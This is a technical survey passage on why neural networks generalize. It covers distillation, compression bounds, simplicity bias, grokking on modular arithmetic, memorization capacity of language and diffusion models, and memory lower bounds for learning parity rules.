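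### Where the improvement is stored

In these experiments with language models, larger models predicted better than smaller ones only when they were trained with stronger weight decay or averaged with other models. A learner limited by its memory should improve when its memory grows, but under the standard training recipe the largest model did worse.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the gain depends on having many parameters. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, which had 2.4 billion parameters in all. They then distilled the ensemble by training one new model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's was 3.36, while the best model of that size trained directly on the original text had reached 3.57. The new model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth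 of the parameters.

A single model of 300 million parameters could also serve as the teacher. Its student, of the same size, reached about 3.43, as good as the estimated limit for a regularized model of unlimited size. Since the number of parameters and the supply of real text had not changed, the first model must have been large enough to hold the better solution, but direct training did not find it. This is strong evidence that memory was not the limit at this size. It doesn't show how little memory would be enough, since distilling into a much smaller model might lose more.

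A lower loss is weak evidence about whether a model's concepts became coarser. Weight decay shrinks parameters, but a rule with small weights can still depend on every feature, as the minimum-norm solutions do. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Mandal and colleagues measured which distinctions their models ignore.

Kim and colleagues' explanation for why ensembles work suggests that ensembles learn finer concepts than single networks do. They draw on a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li about data in which any one of several features is usually enough to get the right answer, but using them all is best. For example, a forager might recognize a poisonous species by its smell or by its gills. A single network tends to learn one cue, and training then does little to make it learn another, while networks with different starting points learn different cues. On this theory, the average of the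 networks, and a student distilled from it, predict better because they use both smell and gills. They would then tell apart two mushrooms that a network relying on smell alone treats as the same.

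## Measuring how simple a large network is

When one network of 300 million parameters predicts much better than another of the same size, parameter count can't explain the difference. Many researchers look instead at effective complexity, the description length of what a trained network has learned. On their account, a network with a billion parameters can learn a simple rule even though it has room for very complicated ones.

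Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that nothing about this is peculiar to neural networks. He distinguishes two kinds of inductive bias. A restriction bias removes hypotheses, for example by allowing only straight lines. A soft bias keeps every hypothesis but prefers some of those that fit the data. The high-degree polynomial with growing penalties, which Goldblum and colleagues also used, has a soft bias. If the points lie on a line, it returns the line, and if they are pure noise, it can still pass through all of them. Wilson also points to a Gaussian process that fitted CIFAR-10 images exactly after researchers altered some of the labels. It still classified new images reasonably well, and its accuracy fell steadily as they altered more labels. He concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization".

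A soft bias can lead a network to form a coarse concept without forcing it to. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its properties, so engineers can build a network that cannot respond to rotation, or one that is only biased toward ignoring it. Wilson reports that the second kind often did as well as the first after very little data, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate or absent. When the second kind ignores rotation, it treats cases it could tell apart as the same, but it can still distinguish them if that fits the data better.

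This account explains generalization only if trained networks really are simple, so someone has to measure their simplicity.

### Compressing a trained network

The Occam bound depends on the length of a hypothesis in bits. Written out in full, a network of 500,000 parameters takes 16 million bits at 32 bits each. With 50,000 training images, the bound's margin over the training error is more than 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shortens the description in several steps.

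They first restrict training to a small subspace of the parameters. The network's weights are

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of d numbers. Training adjusts only w, and each number in w moves all the weights at once in a random direction. Anyone with the same random seed can rebuild θ₀ and P, so only w needs a description.

Next they quantize w, which means rounding each number to one of L levels that training also chooses. Then they encode the result with a code that gives common levels shorter code words. The encoded list takes at most

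⌈d × H(p)⌉ + L × (16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits.

H(p) is the average number of bits per entry, given how often each level occurs. Each level also takes 16 bits for its value and ⌈log₂ d⌉ bits for its frequency. The total includes a few more bits for the settings that were tried, such as d and L, and it goes into the bound along with the training error of the compressed network.

If d is 1,000 and there are seven levels averaging 2 bits per entry, the list takes 2,184 bits. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, the Occam margin is about 11 percentage points. A larger d lets the network fit the data better but takes more bits, so Lotfi and colleagues choose the d that gives the best bound. They use a PAC-Bayes formula that is tighter than the Occam bound, but the trade-off is the same.

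Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first informative generalization bounds for deep networks in 2017, on a two-class version of MNIST. They looked for a large region of good parameter settings around a trained network. In 2018, Wenda Zhou and colleagues obtained informative bounds for ImageNet by using compressed networks.

| Bound | Images | Error at most | Error from guessing |
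|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | MNIST, two classes | 16.1% | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | MNIST | 46% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST | 11.6% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | ImageNet | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet | 93.5% | 99.9% |

The compressed MNIST network is a very simple hypothesis. It takes up 0.38 kilobytes, while a plain list of the 60,000 labels would take about 25. The accuracy guaranteed on ImageNet is barely better than guessing, although ordinary networks classify most of its images correctly.

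The bounds also depend on structure in the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors everywhere in an image, with a fully connected one of the same size. The convolutional network compressed better on ordinary photographs but lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels. When they shuffled the labels, any network that fitted them took more bits to describe than the training data, and the bound rose to 100%. Compressed size therefore distinguishes a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels, which Zhang and colleagues had wanted a measure to do.

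Wilson cites a much tighter CIFAR-10 bound of 16.6% from the same work. Lotfi and colleagues got it by training an ordinary network on some of the images, using the result as the starting point θ₀, and counting only the bits for later changes, which took almost none. Testing the starting network on the remaining images gave guarantees about as good, so they concluded that such bounds do not explain generalization. The 16.6% bound shows that the network did well on images it hadn't seen, but it doesn't measure how simple the network is, so the relevant figure for Wilson's argument is 58.2%.

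The bound also applies only to the compressed copy of a network, which is trained in a small subspace and then rounded. This copy can behave differently from the network people use, and Lotfi and colleagues leave open how to relate the two. Their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to predict better. Wilson writes that larger networks can be stored in less memory after training. They did compress better in some experiments past the interpolation threshold, but the general claim is still a conjecture.

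### Language models with billions of parameters

Earlier bounds for language models counted each document as one example. This left so few examples that only heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 had a guarantee, and those wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the usual derivation fails. But the difference between the loss on a token and the loss expected given the tokens before it averages zero at every step. These differences largely cancel over a long text, and a relative of Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of the usual form.

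The researchers took public copies of the LLaMA 2 models with 2 bits per weight and measured their loss on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. With this many examples, rounding the weights of a finished model is enough.

| Model | Loss at most (bits per token) | Wrong next token at most |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| 13 billion parameters | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.39 | 58.3% |
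| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The 70-billion-parameter model has ten times as many bits as the 7-billion one, so its margin is about √10, or 3.2, times as large. It fits the text better, but not by enough to offset the larger margin. A bound that ranks the models in this order certifies that all three generalize, but it doesn't explain why anyone would prefer the largest. The models are also simple only relative to the data, since 14 billion bits is nearly two gigabytes.

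Unusually, the bound covers only fresh draws of the next token after passages already in the collection, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are possible after most passages, so a model can't do well on fresh draws by repeating the recorded ones. For GPT-2 models of several sizes, they estimated the quantity that the bound limits and found that it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

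The same researchers tested which knowledge a network loses first when it is compressed. They trained small GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas, and other models on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the formula sequences. This fits the idea that a general rule takes fewer bits to store than a list of memorized cases, even if the rule uses every number in the sequence.

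Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, try to avoid the objection about compressed copies by bounding the test error of the unmodified network. They divide the possible inputs into 200 regions and compute the bound from the training error and the number of training images in each region. For 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters, they report upper bounds between 30% and 56%, depending on the network and the choice of regions.

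With their simplest choice of regions, each of these guarantees adds the same 36.65 percentage points to the training error, whatever the network. So even a valid bound of this kind wouldn't be evidence that the network is simple. These bounds may also be invalid. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that fitted 95.2% of about a million random ImageNet labels. The formula implies an error of at most about 41% on new random labels, but the true error is 99.9%. The theorem allows the network to depend on the training data in any way, so either the theorem needs a condition that its statement omits or its proof has a gap.

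### What networks compute before training

Compression bounds measure a network after training. Another approach measures which functions a network design favours before it has seen any data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, drew the weights of a small network at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. Each function gave a yes/no answer for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes/no inputs, so there were 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions.

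The probability P(f) of drawing a function f followed the pattern

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. K(f) measures how well a Lempel-Ziv compressor, the kind used for zip files, shortens the list of 128 answers. It stands in for Kolmogorov complexity. The inequality sets an upper limit, so a simple function can still be improbable.

The strength of this bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K/2) instead, the functions of complexity 100 together outweigh those of complexity 20 by a factor of 2^40, and the network will almost always compute a complex one. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), states that the bias of ordinary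 networks "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias without changing the network's size by drawing the weights from a wider distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions together had most of the probability. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 cases until they fitted perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training cases. The network with the stronger bias (standard deviation 1) predicted simple targets much better. A learner that picked at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance, and all three did badly on very complex targets.

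This is good evidence that preference alone can make the difference, because neither the data nor the number of parameters changed. In a second experiment, Mingard and colleagues gave the learners 100 cases and rejected every solution above a chosen complexity. Each learner did best when this ceiling equalled the complexity of the target. As they raised the ceiling, the random learner's error grew in proportion, while the error of the network with the stronger bias hardly changed. So a limit on complexity helps a learner that has no preference, but adds little for one whose preference suits the target.

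The experiments used tiny functions, and Mingard and colleagues describe the weakly biased network as artificial. However, they find that gradient descent reaches roughly the same functions as sampling networks at random and keeping only those that fit the data. Wilson cites similar evidence from larger tasks, where drawing whole sets of weights at random until one fits can give networks that generalize competitively. His explanation is that as a network grows, solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights fill a larger share of the space of possible weights, so training finds them more easily.

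### Counting what the data determine

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measures this tolerance by counting the directions in parameter space along which the data fix the solution. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the curvatures of the loss around the trained network, one for each direction. The effective dimensionality is

N_eff = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + α),

where α is a regularization constant. A steep direction counts as nearly 1 and a flat one as nearly 0. With α = 1, a network with ten curvatures of 100 and a million of 0.000001 has an effective dimensionality of about 11. This number rises as networks grow towards the interpolation threshold and falls beyond it, as the error on new cases does.

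Flatness has a weakness, since it depends on how one writes the parameters. Rewriting them can make the same solution look flatter or steeper without changing any of its predictions, so a flatter solution does not always generalize better. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use singular learning theory, which handles networks in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. The usual penalty in minimum description length, (k/2) log n for k adjustable numbers, assumes that different settings give different predictions. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of the ideal code by

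λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The number λ is called the learning coefficient, and m its multiplicity.

The proof is based on volume. With n examples, the data can't distinguish between settings whose predictions differ from the truth by less than about 1/n, so the code only has to specify a region of equally good settings, and a larger region takes fewer bits. If there are two parameters, a and b, and the error is a² + b², the good settings form a disc whose area shrinks as 1/n. This gives λ = 1, or k/2 as usual, and at a million examples the disc takes about 20 bits to specify, apart from a constant. If the error is just a², the good settings form a strip whose width shrinks as 1/√n, so λ = ½ and the strip takes about 10 bits. If the error is a²b², a setting is good when either parameter is near zero. λ is still ½, but m is 2, and the region is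 larger than the strip, so it takes about 6 bits.

Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with compressibility in the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. For each model, they measured how much they could compress it before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with larger estimates could be compressed less, and when they compressed by rounding weights, the relation was linear over much of training. The theorem assumes independent examples and a true source that the network can represent exactly. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so the researchers also use compressibility to check the estimates. The agreement shows that the two measures of complexity are related, but not that either predicts accuracy on new text.

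*Learning Capacity* (2023) draws on an analogy with heat capacity in physics, the rate at which a system's energy rises with temperature. If loss plays the part of energy and 1/n the part of temperature, the corresponding quantity is

C = −n² dU/dn,

where U is the average loss at sample size n. If U = 2 + 500/n, then C = 500, which is what a well-behaved family with 1,000 parameters would give, and matches its λ. For large samples, the loss on new cases levels off when plotted against learning capacity, even as the number of parameters keeps growing. For small samples, the loss rises with capacity, like the right-hand half of the classical U-shaped curve. Neither curve shows double descent.

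Removing the peak this way shows that parameter count was the wrong horizontal axis. But learning capacity is itself a good estimate of the loss on new cases, so the relation between the two is smooth partly because of the choice of axis. The relation describes which networks generalize but doesn't explain why they end up with low capacity.

### Regret and the generalization gap

A measure that needs only the training data would avoid some of this. Yang and colleagues propose using the regret of the code in which Alice sends Bob a list of labels. The regret, R = L_preq − L̂, is the length of her message minus its length under the final network. Since Bob ends up with the final weights, they argue that the extra bits must contain a description of those weights. They prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights, in a code suited to the training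 procedure. The proof requires that the network fit its labels well without memorizing them so thoroughly that the weights reveal them, a condition nobody can check directly for a real network.

One study trained 540 image networks on CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size, weight decay, dropout and random seed. It divided the training data into 40 blocks of growing size to compute the regret, an estimate of each network's description length. The regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training images and on new ones. A rival measure, the information the weights hold about the data, correlated at only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, the correlations were similarly strong. Three of those networks had negative regret, which is impossible for a description length, and all three had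 failed to learn even their training images.

This high correlation has a simple partial explanation. Each block's contribution to L_preq is the network's loss on examples it hasn't yet trained on, so the regret is the network's total loss on unseen data at smaller sample sizes, minus its final training loss. It is reasonable to expect this to predict how badly the network will do on more unseen data, whether or not the regret measures simplicity. Weight decay and dropout may also have changed both quantities together.

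Yang and colleagues also turn the regret into a guarantee for a fixed test set, but as printed it always allows every test answer to be wrong. Their description of a network includes a statement of which examples were used for training, which makes the description too long for the guarantee to be useful. For example, there are 66 ways to split 12 examples into 10 for training and 2 for testing. If a rule gets exactly two of the 12 wrong, there is a 1 in 66 chance that both are in the test set. The theorem excludes only outcomes less likely than 1/66 multiplied by further factors below 1, so it can't exclude this one. The same calculation works for any sample sizes, so the case for regret rests on the experiments.

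### Short weights and coarse representations

All these measures describe a network's weights or the function it computes as a whole. Coarse concepts would be a property of its representations, the internal values it computes for each input. Yang and colleagues distinguish compression of the network from compression of its representations and connect the two through the information bottleneck.

In that theory, an encoder φ turns an input X into a representation Z, which should keep what helps to predict the label and little else. Z is compressed if the mutual information I(X;Z) is small, meaning that Z provides few bits of information about X. A forager who represents a mushroom by only its six relevant features out of 20 has a compressed representation and a coarse concept.

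The criterion breaks down when the learner builds the encoder from the same data. Suppose the forager looks up each recorded mushroom in the notebook and writes down one bit, "poisonous" or "safe". The representation could hardly be smaller, but the forager has learned nothing about new mushrooms. To correct for this, one has to count how much the encoder depends on the sample. For a sample of m inputs, written X^m, with representations Z^m,

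I(X^m; Z^m) ≤ I(X^m; Z^m | φ) + I(X^m; φ).

The first term on the right measures how much the representations reveal about the inputs when the encoder is known. The second measures how much the encoder reveals about the inputs it learned from. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues added a similar term to the theory to prove the first rigorous guarantee based on the theory. Yang and colleagues show that the second term is never larger than the average description length of the weights.

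| Encoder | Bits to state the encoder | Bits kept per mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the label in the notebook | 21,000 | 1 |
| Copy all 20 features | a few | 20 |
| Record six features | about 20 | 6 |

They conclude that a network whose weights have a short code is also compressed in the corrected sense of the information bottleneck. Their inequality supports only half of this, because short weights limit the second term but not the first. The encoder that copies all 20 features takes only a few bits to state, but for 1,000 mushrooms whose features are coin tosses, it keeps all 20,000 bits. So a compression bound, a small λ or a low regret can't show that a network has formed coarse concepts.

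Wilson lists representation learning among the ways in which neural networks really are distinctive, so his case for soft preferences doesn't settle this either. There is more direct evidence in the baselines that Yang and colleagues used, which Kawaguchi and colleagues had computed on the same kinds of network. One was the information that representations keep about the inputs, averaged over all layers. It ranked the networks by their gap in loss almost as well as the regret did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.88. Networks that kept less information about their inputs tended to have smaller gaps. But the ordinary correlation was only 0.21, and information is hard to estimate in representations with so many dimensions. Dropout and weight decay also varied here, so we can't tell from the ranking whether discarding detail improved the predictions or whether both followed from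 the training settings.

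## Adding data while the capacity stays fixed

The experiments with growing networks showed that a learner can generalize even when it has room to memorize. The finite-data and finite-memory explanations of abstraction make conflicting predictions about what happens when a learner of fixed size gets more data.

If memory is the limit, more data should force more abstraction. The forager's notebook of 21,000 bits has room for 21 bits on each of 1,000 mushrooms. After 10,000 mushrooms that falls to 2.1 bits each, and after 100,000 to 0.21, so the forager has to drop more detail. If data are the limit, more data should allow finer concepts. Both the best number of bins and the number of features in the forager's best rule grew with the data in this way.

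These predictions are about different quantities, so both can come true. At 10,000 mushrooms, the fine rule and its exceptions take 2,100 bits, a tenth of the notebook's capacity. The forager's concept becomes finer, although the notebook now holds much less about each mushroom. The predictions conflict only when the best rule for the data is too long for the memory. After that, more data can't make the concept any finer.

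A learner may stop storing separate answers and start using a rule because it has run out of room, or because the rule is shorter than the stored answers.

### A table and a rule

Addition with modulus 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Each answer has 113 possible values and takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits to store, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. Suppose a rule for computing the answers takes 2,000 bits. Storing n answers takes 6.82n bits, so the rule takes less space than the stored answers after about 293 examples, or 2.3% of the table.

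| Examples | Bits to store the answers | Bits for the rule | Options with 20,000 bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 682 | 2,000 | Either, and storing is shorter |
| 293 | 1,998 | 2,000 | Either, at about the same length |
| 1,000 | 6,820 | 2,000 | Either, and the rule is shorter |
| 6,385 | 43,500 | 2,000 | Only the rule |
| 12,769 | 87,100 | 2,000 | Only the rule |

A learner that minimizes total description length switches from storing answers to using the rule at about 293 examples, even with unlimited memory. A hard memory limit of 20,000 bits forces the switch only at 2,933 examples, when the answers no longer fit. Between those two points the learner could do either, so its choice shows whether it is responding to description length or to the memory limit.

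One test is to double the memory. A learner then has to switch to the rule at about 5,900 examples, but one that prefers short descriptions still switches at 293. Another test is to take examples away from a learner that already has the rule. If it prefers short descriptions, it should go back to storing answers when fewer than 293 examples remain, whereas a memory limit gives it no reason to. Researchers can also train a neural network for longer, since extra training doesn't increase its capacity.

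### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described small networks that were trained on part of a table like this one. The networks fitted their training examples perfectly but failed on the other pairs. After much more training, they answered those pairs correctly. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking, in which a network generalizes long after fitting its training data, to two mechanisms inside the network, one that stores answers and one that computes them with a rule. The storing mechanism appears first because it is quicker to learn. But weight decay penalizes large parameters, and storing needs larger parameters for every added example, while the rule does not. Above some critical data size, the rule therefore needs smaller parameters than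 storing does, and continued training shifts the network towards it. In their measurements, the parameter size a network needed to answer with a given confidence grew with the data when it memorized random answers, and stayed the same when it used the rule.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the rule. The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock with 113 hours, adds the two angles and picks the answer whose angle matches. It does this on several circles at once, each with a different step size. After adding the angles, it treats 60 + 70 and 1 + 16 as the same. But it can't ignore any detail of the two numbers, because changing either one alone changes the answer. Grokking here is a move to a short rule that resembles the forager's odd-number rule more than a coarse rule.

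Varma and colleagues also trained networks on the full table, then continued training them on only a small part of it. When too few examples remained, accuracy on the removed pairs dropped from 100% to almost nothing, while the networks still got every remaining example right. The drop came at the same data size however strong the weight decay was. The theory predicts this, because weight decay of any strength favours the mechanism that needs smaller weights.

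The networks had about 227,000 parameters, judging by the published dimensions. If each parameter stored 0.78 bits, the rate that *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured in similar networks, they had room for about 177,000 bits, about twice what the full table needs. In that case, lack of room cannot explain why they learned the rule, and they lost it when it was no longer the more efficient option.

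The critical dataset size is hard to determine. Networks that already had the rule fell to about 70% accuracy when 800 to 1,000 examples remained, but one trained from scratch reached the same accuracy with about 2,000. At 6.82 bits an answer, those sizes would suit a rule of 5,500 to 13,600 bits, several times the 2,000 bits assumed above. The comparison is loose, because weight decay penalizes large parameters rather than bits. Varma and colleagues also accept that their explanation is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suspect that ordinary training has a similar but weaker preference even without it.

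In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), networks with wider layers needed less data to reach near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, although they could have stored a longer table. A memory limit would not predict this result.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* examined network size more closely, using division instead of addition and training on half of all pairs. With modulus 113, this gave 6,328 examples, whose answers take up about 43,000 bits, enough to fill a network of about 55,000 parameters. Slightly smaller networks still learned the task, so they must have found something shorter than the table of answers. Somewhat larger networks had room for the table but generalized straight away, and only still larger ones memorized first.

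The researchers explain this by speed. They timed how long networks took to fit random answers and found that the time depended on the share of a network's capacity the answers would fill. By their fitted curve, a network needs about 37 passes through the data when the answers fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. Larger networks therefore memorize the same data faster, and grokking began near the size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule. The data also grow with the modulus, and the fitted curves implied that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorize first. In tests, none did at 193, 197 or 199, but some did at 173, 181 and 191. The limit is approximate because the curves come from only ten moduli.

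### Language models past their capacity

*How much do language models memorize?* has better evidence for a hard limit. In it, John Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of networks built like GPT-2 and measured their capacity with sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits per sequence. The networks memorized small collections completely. As the collections grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a network of 6.86 million parameters, that was 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

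Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which came from networks trained on invented facts. The estimates depend on the design and the task, and are lower bounds because training may not find the most compact way to store something.

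Ordinary language models are trained on far more text than they could store. Morris and colleagues cite one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token.

They then trained networks on 64-token passages of real web text, with duplicates removed. To measure memorization, they compared how many bits a network needed to encode a training passage with how many a reference model trained on much more text needed. Networks trained on a small collection could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, but those trained on a large one completed training passages hardly more often than new ones. With more data, it also became harder to tell from a network's loss on a passage whether the passage was in its training set. For a network with 1.5 billion parameters, a score for such guesses fell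 from 0.96 with 19 million training examples to 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 is chance.

These results match what a memory limit predicts about the detail kept on each example. Morris and colleagues also found that predictions on new text got worse as the collection approached the network's capacity, then improved quickly once the collection exceeded it, starting at around 100,000 passages. They suggest, as one possible theory, that a network that can no longer store passages one by one is "forced to share information" between them, and so generalizes.

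The match in size is good evidence that capacity matters, but it doesn't show that networks generalize because they run out of room. In linear regression, a well-chosen penalty on large weights removed the same peak, and the arithmetic networks, trained with weight decay, learned a rule while half their capacity was unused. Repeating the experiment of Morris and colleagues with tuned weight decay would show whether networks trained on text can generalize long before they are full. If they can, capacity sets only the point by which they must stop storing examples.

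### Image generators that stop copying

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In training, the network sees images with noise added and learns to predict the clean version. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

On a finite set of training images x₁, x₂ and so on, the denoiser with the lowest possible training error has an exact formula. Given a noisy image y, it returns the weighted average

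f(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)),

where ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the images, σ is the noise level and the weights add up to 1. Suppose y is at distance 1 from one training image and 1.2 from another. When σ = 1, the weights are 55% and 45%, so the result is a blend. When σ = 0.1, the nearer image gets all but about a billionth of the weight. As the noise falls to zero, the output therefore becomes a copy of a training image. This denoiser is an exemplar model, with a similarity measure that becomes so sharp that it stops pooling.

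Large networks trained on many images do not behave like this. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained the same network design on sets of 1 to 100,000 photographs of faces. With up to 100 images, the network reproduced its training set, and with 1,000 it produced distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, it denoised new faces as well as those it had trained on. When they trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 faces and started both from the same noise, the networks produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble images in either training set. This is stronger evidence of generalization than a good test score, because it shows that the result hardly depended on which examples the network was trained on.

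They attribute this to an inductive bias that suits photographs. Near any given image, the network keeps some patterns of variation, such as waves that follow the contours of a face, and shrinks others almost to nothing. This is a local kind of abstraction, because small changes in the shrunken patterns barely affect the output. When they trained networks on artificial images for which these were the wrong patterns to keep, the networks still kept some of them and denoised less well than they could have.

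Since 100,000 images might exceed a network's capacity, this experiment alone can't separate the two explanations. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, separated them by tracking networks over very long training. They trained networks with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as its second nearest.

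The networks learned to make good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many training images they had. They began copying training images later, after about 300 steps per image in the training set.

| Training images | Good images from step | Copying from about step |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9,800,000 |

By this arithmetic, the two times coincide at about 333 images. With more images, the network generalizes for a period that ends if training continues. The delay remained when every step used the whole set, so it was not due to the network seeing each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the exact solution becoming very irregular as images are added, since networks learn smooth functions long before irregular ones.

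They also varied the size of the network from 1 to 16 million parameters. Wider networks learned to make good images sooner and began copying sooner in the same proportion, so the critical data size hardly changed. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a rate taken from language models, the 4-million-parameter network would have room for about 1,750 uncompressed images, well above 333. Beyond a larger training set size, which depends on the network, the network cannot represent the exact solution and never copies, however long it trains.

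The two limits probably explain why some results seem to disagree. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), larger diffusion models continued to memorize at larger training set sizes. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), which also kept the data fixed, a network of width 4,096 had memorized over 95% of its examples after 4,000 passes, while one of width 256 had memorized barely 10% after 100,000. A small network may lack the capacity to memorize more or may need more time, and only longer training would show which. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that, in most practical uses, the data are so plentiful that a model would start copying only after any reasonable training budget had run out.

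Diffusion models also provide a test of whether more data permit finer concepts. The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained them on data generated by a hierarchy of grammar rules. With moderate amounts of data, a model learned only the lowest levels of the hierarchy before it began to memorize, but with more data it learned every level before memorizing. This agrees with the digit experiment, in which extra data also led networks of a fixed size to learn distinctions they had missed, as they moved from the digit's shape to individual watermarks.

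### Paying for memory with data

The forager's fine rule takes only 1,100 bits to store, but finding it required full records of the mushrooms. Learning a rule can take much more memory than storing it, and a learner without that memory may need more data to compensate.

Suppose an odd-number rule holds in the woods, but the forager doesn't know which of the 20 features count, which leaves about a million possible sets. A forager who keeps full records can treat each record as an equation and combine the equations by Gaussian elimination. Each independent record halves the number of possible sets, so a little over 20 mushrooms are usually enough, and their records take up about 440 bits. A forager with almost no memory can hold one candidate set at a time, which takes 20 bits, and move on to the next when a mushroom contradicts it. A wrong candidate survives each test with probability one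 half, so rejecting it takes two mushrooms on average, and finding the right set takes about a million mushrooms.

Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n to learn a parity rule over n features. For 1,000 features the threshold is 40,000 bits, enough to store about 40 examples, although the learned rule takes only 1,000 bits. For 20 features the threshold is 16 bits, less than the rule itself takes, so the theorem matters only for larger problems.

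The proof treats each memory state as a statement about which rules are still possible. If a state narrows the rules down a lot, the chance that random examples lead to it is about 2^(−cn²), for some constant c. To be likely to reach such a state, the learner needs so many of them that its memory must have a number of bits proportional to n². The theorem assumes that the learner sees each example once. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), even a learner that goes through its examples twice needs at least about 2^(d√n) of them, for some constant d, if its memory is much smaller than n^1.5 bits.

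Abstraction can't make up for the missing memory here, because a coarse rule that leaves out even one feature in the set does no better than guessing.

Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, study a learner with an endless supply of examples. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. It sees strings from one of them and must eventually produce only strings from that language, including new ones. They prove that a learner can do this even if it remembers only the current example, provided that no example repeats forever and the learner answers with a whole set of strings at a time.

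A learner without memory loses coverage. Suppose the candidate languages are all whole numbers, the even numbers and the odd numbers. When this learner sees 8, it can safely answer only with the even numbers, and when it sees 7, only with the odd numbers. If the true language is all whole numbers, each answer covers half of it, however long the stream continues. A learner that stores the 7 and later sees 8 can safely answer with all whole numbers, the only candidate that contains both.

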